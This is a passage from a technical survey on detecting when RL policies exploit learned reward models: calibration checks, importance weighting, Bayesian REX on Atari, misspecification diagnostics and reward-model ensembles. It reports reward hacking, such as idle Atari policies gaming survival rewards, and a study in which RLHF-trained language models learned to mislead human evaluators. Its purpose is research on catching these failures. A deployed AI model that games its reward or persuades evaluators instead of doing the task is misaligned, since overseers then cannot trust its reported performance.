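Repeated testing requires more labels. A developer who tests ten checkpoints at the 5% level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% per test brings this back to about 5% but raises the number of labels needed per checkpoint from 42 to 69. Correlation between labels also increases the number needed. If each annotator judges ten pairs and labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs about 80 labels to get as much information as 42 independent ones would give.

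Changes in the gap between predicted and observed rates are harder to measure than the gap itself. Suppose the predicted rate is 80% at two checkpoints, and the observed rate falls from 70% to 60%, with 200 labels at each checkpoint. The gap grows from 10 to 20 points, but that increase is only about 2.1 standard errors. A few dozen labels can reveal a serious error, but tracking its growth takes hundreds.

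### Reusing old labels

Importance weighting can stretch the budget by making old labels stand in for new ones. Each old pair contains two outputs of the starting policy $\pi_0$. To estimate the gap for the current policy $\pi$, the developer weights each pair by how much more likely its output A has become:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(A_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid x_i)}, \qquad \text{gap} \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i-y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

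Language models assign every output a probability, so the developer can compute these weights exactly. But if a few pairs have most of the weight, the estimate is little better than one from those pairs alone. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, approximates the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise estimate.

If rewards are normally distributed and the policy is the ideal KL-penalized one, the loss depends only on the ratio of the rewards' standard deviation $s$ to the KL coefficient $\lambda$. The divergence is $(s/\lambda)^2/2$, and $n$ old labels are worth about $n\,e^{-(s/\lambda)^2}$ new ones. If both outputs in a pair must represent the current policy, the weights multiply and the exponent doubles.

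| $s/\lambda$ | KL divergence (nats) | Worth of 10,000 old labels, one output reweighted | Worth of 10,000 old labels, both outputs reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 7,788 | 6,065 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3,679 | 1,353 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1,054 | 111 |
| 2 | 2 | 183 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 | less than 1 |

Old labels are therefore useful early in training but nearly useless later. At a divergence of 2 nats, 10,000 old labels are still enough for the 42-label test if only one output needs reweighting.

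The Pareto $k$ diagnostic indicates when a few weights dominate. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights and reports the shape parameter $k$, which is larger for heavier tails. The fitted distribution has infinite variance when $k$ is above 0.5 and an infinite mean when $k$ is 1 or more. Analysts commonly distrust estimates with $k$ above about 0.7. In the example with $s/\lambda=2$ and 10,000 old labels, $k$ is about 0.6 when one output is reweighted and 0.9 when both are. Pareto smoothed importance sampling also replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted distribution.

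Neither measure detects outputs that are missing from the old data. In the earlier example, a flaw occurs in one output in 1,000, and the reward model scores flawed outputs at 10 and all others at 0. A set of 500 old outputs has a 61% chance of containing no flawed one. If it contains none, all 500 have the same weight and the effective sample size is the full 500, even though flawed outputs make up 96% of what the ideal policy produces at $\lambda=1$. The average weight reveals the problem because weights average one under the starting policy, but here they average 0.04, which means that the old outputs represent only about 4% of the current policy's.

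In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used importance weights to retrain the reward model instead of checking it. They argue that a misspecified reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is generally not the best one for the current policy, even with unlimited labels. In a two-dimensional toy problem, ordinary training stalled, but training led to a nearly optimal policy when they reweighted the old data and refitted the reward model after every 200,000 samples.

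For language models, the method had to flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. With a one-billion-parameter policy trained to summarize posts, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model and averaged over three runs. But the method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Because the weights were nearly uniform, it is unclear how much reweighting the labels contributed to the rest.

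### A reward that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor, at the company FuturixAI, measured calibration throughout a training run. Their reward was the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct, as estimated by the company's 26-billion-parameter judge model. They calibrated the reward once on 1,024 labeled answers from other models and then froze it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on this reward for 100 steps and compared all 25,600 answers it produced with a key that the judge was not given.

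The judge's ECE on these answers was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same language model but took its probabilities from the next-token predictions, had an ECE of 0.141 in its own run. The first judge's average reward was 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy at every stage. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as when the answer key supplied the reward.

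The judge was less well calibrated when the researchers trained a policy only on problems the policy usually failed. The average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge had been calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not carry over to a set where most answers were wrong. Even so, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, and the policy improved slightly on the separate test. An 11-point gap can therefore arise from harder prompts, without any exploitation. ECE alone would not have shown that the judge was slightly underconfident on the full set but overconfident on the hard problems.

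This study shows that a reward can still be calibrated after 100 steps of optimization. Because no exploitation arose, the study does not show that calibration checks detect it. The study also covers only one run per reward, in mathematics, with an answer key in place of human preferences.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested an ordinary reward model by passing single scores through the logistic function. The resulting probabilities averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. Preference labels don't fix a reward's baseline, so this is a poor test of how well such a model predicts comparisons. A developer should compute calibration from differences in reward between answers.

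### A reward that a policy did exploit

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose changes to language model training. Running every proposal would have cost millions of dollars, so they used a second language model's predictions of each proposal's benefit as the reward. This second model based its predictions on a set of past experiments in its prompt. The researchers could still run selected proposals and measure their real effect.

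When the set of past experiments stayed fixed at 100, the policy exploited the predictions. The researchers ran 240 proposals at each of several checkpoints to measure this. The gap between predicted and real reward reached about 2.0 after 96 steps, on a training scale from −6 to 6. The predictions ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, worse than guessing.

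Their method, LM2LM, instead periodically ran 31 to 38 of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and added the results to the prompt. The gap then stayed below 1 and fell to 0.17 by step 128, while ranking accuracy stayed at 61% or higher. Lin and colleagues also scored the same proposals with the original and updated sets of experiments to separate the effect of the new results from differences between the two policies. At step 96, the predictions ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated set and 46% with the original.

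A check may need only a little evidence. In one case, the original predictions gave a reward of 0.7 to 1.25 to a change in the amount of text processed in each training update, but its real reward was about −1.46. When the set of experiments stayed fixed, this change grew from about 30% to 79% of the policy's proposals for one family of models. LM2LM ran seven such proposals after step 16, and five of them made the model worse. The predicted reward then dropped to −1.66, and the share of these proposals fell to 8%.

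The choice of proposals to test made a large difference. With 200 real experiments in every case, LM2LM's proposals reduced the loss of conventional language models by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte. The reduction was 14.8 when 100 random experiments were added at the start, and 10.8 when the tested proposals were chosen at random from the current policy. The last figure was lower partly because one randomly chosen change happened to help on its training task. The predictions began to favor that change, and it grew to 53% of the proposals for one model family in the final test, where it did harm on average. These results support weighting checks toward high-scoring proposals, but they also show the danger of feeding a few noisy results straight back into the reward.

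With fixed experiments, the average gap rose sharply only after step 64. By then, 46% of the proposals that training reinforced were worse than their group's average, up from 18% at step 16, so the average gap was not the earliest sign of trouble. Training depends on how the reward ranks outputs for the same prompt, and that ranking can fail while the average prediction still looks acceptable. A developer should therefore also label some pairs of outputs from the current policy and check how often the reward model ranks them correctly.

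LM2LM is the closest of these studies to a direct test, because the gap grew with exploitation and targeted measurements reduced it. But its predictions were single numbers without a Bayesian posterior, and its rewards were measurable experimental gains, which are less noisy and harder to influence than human preference labels.

### When the labelers are fooled

A calibration check assumes that the new labels are right. Suppose the reward model predicts that the current policy will win 80% of its comparisons, when it deserves to win only 60%. If labelers are fooled in half of the comparisons the policy should lose, they will also record a win rate of 80%, and the check will pass however many labels the developer collects.

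*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published in 2025, reported that this can happen in ordinary training. After RLHF, models got better at convincing human evaluators on reading-comprehension and programming tasks without getting better at the tasks.

A later reanalysis of the code disputed the reading-comprehension result. During policy training, the reward model never received the story, and the policy received only the opening, which was not enough to answer the question in about 88% of the training examples. With a newer model, revised prompts and the full story, accuracy rose from 36% to 70% during training, and the exploitation disappeared. The exploitation also disappeared with the new model and prompts but without the full story, although accuracy stayed near chance. The missing text was therefore not the whole explanation. The reanalysis reran only one of the original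 settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the story to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long text.

The dispute weakens the evidence that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but both sides accept that training on flawed judgments can reward persuasion over accuracy. Labelers for a calibration check therefore need the source material and enough time to use it, especially if the original annotators had neither.

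A developer can also audit the labels. In the example above, a quarter of the current policy's recorded wins are mistakes, so experts who re-examine ten of those wins have a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake. Labelers make some mistakes on any material, so the experts should also re-examine comparisons between two outputs of the starting policy. If mistakes are clearly more common among the current policy's wins than in those comparisons, its outputs now win more often than their quality justifies. This audit works only on tasks where the experts can tell which answer is better.

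## Using the reward posterior to judge a whole policy

A developer can compute how a policy would score under many reward functions that fit the existing labels, without new labels on the policy's outputs. If the policy has a high average score but scores very poorly under some of those functions, it may be exploiting errors in the reward. Unlike model criticism, which checks the posterior, this method takes the posterior as given, so it can catch an exploit only if the posterior is uncertain about the behavior involved.

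### Bayesian REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, tested this idea on Atari games. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), starts from 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked from worst to best, and has four steps:

1. Train a network to compress each game screen $s$ into 64 numbers, its features $\phi(s)$. The network learns from the rankings and from tasks that need no ranking, such as working out which action the player took between two screens. Then freeze the network.
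2. Define the reward of a screen as a weighted sum of its features. The return of a game, meaning its total reward, is then $w^\top\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of the features over all its screens.
3. Draw many weight vectors $w$ from the posterior. The likelihood is a Bradley–Terry model of the 66 pairs of recordings, with returns in place of rewards, and every weight vector has length one.
4. Play the policy 100 times, average its feature sums to get $\Phi_\pi$, compute $w^\top\Phi_\pi$ for every draw, and take the 5th percentile.

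Freezing the features makes sampling from the reward posterior fast. A laptop produced 100,000 draws in about five minutes. An earlier Bayesian method took more than ten hours per draw because it had to train a policy for every proposed reward function.

If the posterior is right, the policy's true return exceeds the 5th percentile with 95% probability. Brown and colleagues caution that this bound depends on good features, accurate rankings and a sampler that has explored the posterior well. They left detecting a missing feature to future work.

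### Policies that do nothing

Many learned rewards for Atari games are higher for longer games, so a policy that survives without playing can earn a high learned reward. Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that never acts. For comparison, they trained another policy on the real game score and saved four checkpoints of increasing skill. In Breakout, they also evaluated a policy trained on the most probable learned reward.

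| Game | Policy | Predicted mean return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best checkpoint | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Best checkpoint | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best checkpoint | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

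In Beam Rider, the mean ranked doing nothing above every checkpoint, but the 5th percentile revealed the exploit. In Seaquest, the 5th percentile missed the exploit by a wide margin. In Breakout, the policy that actually scored 401 looked far riskier than doing nothing, whose 5th percentile fell between those of the two weakest checkpoints (0.5 and 3.7). In the other two games, Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing had a lower predicted mean than every checkpoint, so there was no exploit to catch.

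### What the rankings left uncertain

The 5th percentile depends on how precisely the rankings determine the weights that matter for a particular policy. If the posterior over weights is roughly normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\text{5th percentile} \approx \mu^\top\Phi_\pi - 1.645\sqrt{\Phi_\pi^\top\Sigma\,\Phi_\pi}$$

Suppose we infer from the rankings that each step of survival is worth 0.02 points, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A competent policy that survives for 2,000 steps has a mean return of 40 and a 5th percentile of about 24. An idle policy that survives for 100,000 steps has a mean of 2,000 and a 5th percentile of about 1,180, so it looks much better by both measures.

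Now suppose the idle policy's screens also have a feature that never appeared in the recordings, and that the feature's weight has mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The policy's mean return is still 2,000, but its 5th percentile falls to about −1,390. The same uncertainty lowers the 5th percentile for good policies. A skilled policy that survives for 8,000 steps on equally unfamiliar screens has a mean return of 160 and a 5th percentile of about −110, even if those screens are exactly what people want.

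Seaquest resembles the case where survival is the only feature. Brown and colleagues do not explain the miss, but dividing the predicted returns by game length suggests a reason. Under the posterior, idle and skilled play had about the same predicted return per step, 0.0247 for the idle policy and 0.0246 for the best checkpoint. The idle policy's total was higher because its games lasted 44 times as long. The prior may have contributed, because it excluded any reward function that gave the worst recording a negative return, which favors functions that reward survival.

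In Beam Rider, the idle policy's predicted mean was only 0.001 points per step, compared with 0.019 for the best checkpoint, and some draws gave it a large negative return. The rankings were apparently not enough to determine whether the idle policy's screens were good or bad.

For Breakout, Brown and colleagues suggest that the recordings were too weak. The best one scored 32, so the rankings could not rule out reward functions that favored hitting only the lower layers of bricks. A policy that broke the upper layers did badly under those functions. The idle policy never released the ball, so its screen stayed close to the opening screen of any game, and nearly every draw gave it a small positive return.

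Recordings of human play in Space Invaders support the explanation based on episode length. A player who hid behind a barrier and never fired scored zero but survived for 938 steps, with a 5th percentile of 39.0. Another who shot at only two columns of aliens scored 315 and survived for 728 steps, with a 5th percentile of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the order reversed, with 13.8 for hiding and 15.0 for shooting.

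The researchers wrote the idle policy by hand, but they also tested an exploit that arose in training. A Beam Rider policy trained on an earlier version of the learned reward had learned to survive by moving back and forth between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It scored 2.2 over 2,000 steps, while a policy trained on the real score scored 2,135.2. The bound was lower for the exploit, with a 5th percentile of 10.2 compared with 19.5 for the policy trained on the real score. But the bound was too generous to a policy trained on the current learned reward, which had the highest 5th percentile of the three, 38.1, and scored only 649.4.

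### Repairing the posterior with one or two rankings

A few more rankings corrected the errors in Seaquest and Breakout. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one game by the policy that scored 401, ranked above the original recordings, and one idle game, ranked below them. After they resampled the posterior, the good policy's 5th percentile rose from −370.2 to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding a single 3,000-step segment of idle play lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile from 842.5 to −578.2.

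In Breakout, the posterior was uncertain about the good policy, and the new ranking resolved that uncertainty. In Seaquest, the new ranking contradicted the posterior, because nearly every draw predicted that a full idle game would rank above the recordings. Comparing that prediction with the new ranking before refitting would have been a predictive check, which the model would have failed. Both repairs required someone to look at the suspicious policy and rank its behavior, although the percentile bound was meant to make such labels unnecessary.

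### Comparison with dropout and ensembles

Brown and colleagues repeated the evaluation with an ensemble of five separately trained networks and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to imitate draws from a posterior. Each cell below gives the 5th percentile for doing nothing, followed by the range for the four checkpoints. The methods use different scales, so only comparisons within a cell are meaningful.

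| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1,557 (8 to 32) | −5,644 (−304 to −64) | −3,386 (−2 to 11) |
| Breakout | 1.0 (0.5 to 6.2) | −95,987 (−2,140 to −506) | 3,912 (5 to 29) |
| Enduro | −32 (48 to 193) | −3,876 (−157 to 270) | 850 (398 to 422) |
| Seaquest | 843 (11 to 25) | −28,210 (−889 to −321) | 10,479 (50 to 214) |
| Space Invaders | 4 (21 to 64) | −312 (−137 to 9) | −9 (1 to 16) |

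The ensemble ranked a policy that does nothing below all four checkpoints in every game. Bayesian REX did so in three games and dropout in two. The Breakout comparison is not quite fair, because the idle games lasted 7,000 steps for Bayesian REX and 99,994 for the other methods.

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, the ensemble also gave the best checkpoint a lower 5th percentile than the weakest one, probably because better policies play longer games and disagreement between the networks adds up over time. Brown and colleagues therefore considered its bounds for Beam Rider uninformative. A developer who wants to stop bad policies even if that means rejecting good ones might still prefer the ensemble, but five games and one simple exploit are too little evidence to choose a method.

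### When no reward function explains the person

If the reward model is misspecified, all the draws may be wrong together, and no percentile of them will reveal it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, looked for signs of this in people's behavior. They treat a person's demonstration $x$ as a noisy attempt to minimize a cost $C_\theta(x)$:

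$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}$$

The person moves at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always chooses the best path under $\theta$ when $\beta$ is large. Researchers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with $\theta$. They fix the length of $\theta$ at one, because doubling $\theta$ would otherwise have the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If some $\theta$ explains the demonstrations well, the posterior concentrates around that $\theta$ and a high $\beta$, but if none does, it spreads over every $\theta$ at the lowest values of $\beta$.

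Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot's hypotheses covered only the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from a table and a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ for the right hypothesis. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no hypothesis covered, $\beta$ was low throughout.

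The method was also sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. With a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The two were confounded, like length and useful facts in the earlier example. The method was underconfident when people wanted the cup close to the table, because they lowered it gradually, while lowering it immediately scored better under the robot's cost function. A single demonstration was then inconclusive even though the robot had the right hypothesis, but all 12 together identified it.

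Bobu and colleagues also estimated $\beta$ when a person pushes the robot to correct its movement. They compare the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the assumed penalty for effort. A push much larger than necessary was probably meant to change something else, so the robot learns less from it. In a study with 12 other people, learning less from such pushes significantly reduced the robot's errors when people corrected a feature it didn't know, and made no significant difference when it knew the feature.

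For preference labels, $\beta$ would multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. In the toy length model, fitting the original pairs gives $\beta=1$. Suppose a developer adds one new pair for every 100 old ones, each comparing a 2,000-word answer with a 100-word answer, and people choose the shorter one 90% of the time. The best-fitting $\beta$ falls to about 0.25. But careless annotators would also lower $\beta$, and a predictive check on the new pairs alone would show the misfit more directly. Bobu and colleagues also warn that with an expressive set of hypotheses, misspecification can look like slight noise until the person has given much more input. This is a serious limitation for neural reward models, which are far more expressive than a model with three features.

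### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a reward that a designer has written down. As Bobu and colleagues describe it, the method treats this stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the stated reward leads to nearly optimal behavior in the environments $E$ for which the designer chose it. The posterior over true rewards is

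$$P(r_{\text{true}}\mid r_{\text{stated}},E)\;\propto\;P(r_{\text{stated}}\mid r_{\text{true}},E)\,P(r_{\text{true}})$$

The first factor on the right is large if a policy that optimizes the stated reward in $E$ also earns a high true reward.

Suppose a designer awards one point per 100 words, having considered only tasks with answers of up to 500 words. The true reward might keep rising with length, or it might fall sharply after 500 words. The stated reward works equally well for those tasks in either case, so the posterior includes both possibilities. A 2,000-word answer scores well under one and badly under the other, so a low percentile of its reward under the posterior would flag it. The posterior in the toy length model does not flag such an answer.

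Bobu and colleagues point out that inverse reward design still needs the true reward to be among its hypotheses. If the designer's prior contained only rewards that rise steadily with length, the 2,000-word answer would pass.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) later applied reward posteriors to language models. They trained models of 70 million to about 1 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired the trained models' outputs with the original models' outputs and tried to recover the reward from these pairs alone. The inferred reward was linear in frozen features, and they approximated its posterior with a normal distribution. They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

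The first round left the reward too uncertain. When Bou and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter policy on the mean of the first-round posterior, it exploited the reward by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on the means from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did when the classifier itself supplied the reward. Exploitation therefore occurred when the posterior was wide. But the later rounds also had more data and a more accurate mean reward, which could explain the improvement even if the posterior's width played no role.

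The diagnostics flagged unfamiliar inputs. Prompts with irrelevant keywords inserted had higher uncertainty, and the variance of an output's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the output's Mahalanobis distance (which scales each feature by how much it varies) from the training data. A high correlation is expected in a linear model, because the more a feature varies in the training data, the more precisely the data determine its weight, which makes the formulas for variance and distance nearly the same. Bou and colleagues do not report either diagnostic for the fragments that the exploiting policy produced.

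They also propose that a posterior that widens from one round to the next is a sign of conflicting data or misspecification. Theirs narrowed in every round, and with this model it could hardly have done otherwise. Once the fit has converged, the variance $\sigma^2_{k,j}$ of weight $j$ after round $k$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{k,j}} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2_{k-1,j}} + \alpha^2\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[P_i(1-P_i)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_{ij})^2$$

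Here $P_i$ is the predicted probability that the trained model's output wins pair $i$, $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference between the two outputs in feature $j$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. No term in the sum can be negative, so the variance cannot rise, even if the new labels contradict all the old ones. A better test would be to hold out each round's labels and predict them from the previous round's posterior.

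### Finding features that people taught poorly

A posterior can also be misleading because people demonstrated some features of the task carelessly. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might want it to avoid a laptop, but concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, search for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Features that people attend to should vary less than those they neglect.

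Some features normally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to different subsets of the features, record the variances, and calculate which set of neglected features best explains the real demonstrations. This resembles a predictive check with variance as the discrepancy, except that it compares several simulated explanations instead of testing one fitted model.

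High variance doesn't show whether a person neglected a feature or doesn't care about it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations with one neglected feature, this recovered the true reward better than asking about features at random. In a study with 12 people, the robot always named the feature that needed attention, so the study tested how people respond to the request, not whether the robot can identify the right feature.

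In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) then use the diagnosis to edit the posterior. They leave it unchanged for well-taught features, flatten it for neglected ones, and concentrate it near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. The robot then asks people to compare pairs of movements, choosing the pairs whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most.

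Across 20 simulated settings, the edited posterior outperformed the original by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Much of the gain seems to have come from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features. In a study with 12 people, the edited posterior also did significantly better after ten questions, but the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis. In the simulations, the diagnosis sometimes marked a well-taught feature as neglected, which discarded good evidence and made the reward worse until enough new answers replaced it.

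Flattening the posterior could help with the overconfidence in Seaquest, because an uncertain weight on survival would greatly lower the idle policy's 5th percentile. But someone would first have to identify survival as the doubtful feature, which is difficult when the features are 64 unnamed network outputs. The robot studies also involved little optimization. In simulation, each recovered reward was tested by selecting the 20 highest-scoring of 10,000 recorded movements, which is much less likely to exploit the reward's errors than training a policy against it.

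## Disagreement between reward models

Developers often estimate uncertainty about a reward by training several reward models instead of computing a posterior. The set of models is called an ensemble, and the spread of their scores for the same output is called ensemble disagreement. If the models make different errors, an output that exploits one model's error gets a high score from that model and ordinary scores from the others. Measuring disagreement requires no new human labels, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models make.

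### Where the differences come from

Coste and colleagues describe a typical recipe in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They took one pretrained language model, attached a new output layer to produce the score, and fine-tuned five copies on the same preference pairs with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training pairs. Each copy was trained on all the data because a model trained on fewer pairs is less accurate.

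Different seeds do not always produce different reward functions. In the toy length model, the training loss has a single lowest point, so five members trained on the same labels would all arrive at $\theta=1$. All five would score a 2,000-word answer exactly 19 points above a 100-word answer, even though the posterior standard deviation of that lead is 4.3 points with 100 training pairs. Training each member on a different random resample of the pairs (bootstrapping) would give about the right spread. A large network's loss has many low points, so seeds alone do produce some disagreement, but it need not match the uncertainty that the labels leave.

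Ensemble members also need a common baseline. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well they fit the preference labels, so the constant can differ between members. Suppose one member scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. Both predict the same preference, but their scores for the first answer have a variance of 50, and the lower score always comes from the first member. To center the scores near zero, they add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same penalty for its ensembles and warns that practitioners often overlook this step.

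### Combining the scores

An optimizer needs one number for each output. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, where $\hat\mu$ is their mean and $\hat\sigma^2$ their variance:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\hat\mu, \qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}}=\hat\mu - c\,\hat\sigma^2$$

Suppose four members give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the minimum is −1. The sample variance (dividing by four) is 3.2, so the variance rule with $c=0.5$ gives 0.6.

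A single member that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the mean. The minimum prevents overrating as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but one member that greatly underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected. The variance rule is a compromise, and the developer has to choose $c$, which sets its strength. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, and found the minimum generally worse than the other rules.

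Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat an output's reward as a probability distribution $p(r)$, which could come from an ensemble or a posterior. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, but pays for the change in proportion to its KL divergence. The effective reward is the worst the adversary can do:

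$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies $p(r)$ by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Substituting this $Q$ gives

$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\lambda^2} - \cdots$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$, and $\kappa_3$ measures its skew. When $\lambda$ is very large, changing the distribution costs the adversary too much and only the mean remains. When $\lambda$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If $p$ is normal, every term after the variance is zero, which gives the variance rule with $c = 1/(2\lambda)$.

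The table applies the formula to the answer with scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1.

| $\lambda$ | Exact formula | Mean minus $\hat\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −13.8 |

At $\lambda=0.1$, the variance rule gives a value far below the lowest score of any member. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. The scores in this example are far from normally distributed, so the later terms matter.

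Hahami and colleagues propose $1/(2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient from policy training, as a default so that developers don't have to tune $c$. This assumes that the penalty on the adversary for changing the reward distribution is as strong as the penalty on the policy for moving away from its starting point. They link the two penalties for simplicity, acknowledging that they play different roles, and do not test the default in experiments.

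Bayesian reasoning alone does not require a penalty on variance. The usual training objective, averaged over the posterior, depends only on the posterior mean of each output's reward. If the posterior is correct, that mean remains unbiased even for outputs selected because they score highly. Hahami and colleagues give a Bayesian derivation that treats high reward as evidence that an output is optimal, and in it variance raises the effective reward. A penalty therefore makes sense mainly as protection against a wrong posterior, or for a risk-averse developer.

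Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate is about $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, where $k$ is the number of ensemble members. The error is 71% with five members and 32% with 20, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because skew and the higher terms are even harder to estimate.

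### Errors that every member shares

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble scores an output 2 points too high, and their separate errors around that have a standard deviation of 0.3, or a variance of 0.09. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, the variance penalty is $0.09/(2\times0.1)=0.45$, so the output is still overrated by 1.55 points. Using the minimum score instead does no better, because the lowest of five such scores is on average only 0.35 points below their mean.

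The remaining error of 1.55 points has a large effect on the policy. Under the ideal KL-penalized solution, it makes the overrated output's relative weight about 5 million times too large at this coefficient. The effect is even larger if the members disagree just as much about accurately scored outputs, because those outputs also lose 0.45 points and the disagreement penalty does nothing to stop the policy from favoring the overrated one.

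Now suppose one member overrates the output by 10 points and the other four score it correctly. The mean is again 2 points too high, but the variance is 20, more than 200 times as large as before. The exact formula then leaves an overestimate of only 0.02 points. The two ensembles have the same average error, but disagreement reveals it only when a single member makes the error.

Adding reward models to an ensemble does not help if they all share the same bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that growing such an ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the biased average reward. If the models' errors average to zero, the ensemble approaches the gold reward.

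### Gains in best-of-n and reinforcement learning

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran experiments that followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The ensemble members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In one version, the researchers reversed a random quarter of the labels to imitate the disagreement common among human annotators. They applied best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 draws and, separately, trained policies for 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

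Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward of best-of-$n$ by up to about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Gold reward did not fall when the ensemble combined its models' scores with the minimum or the variance rule, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

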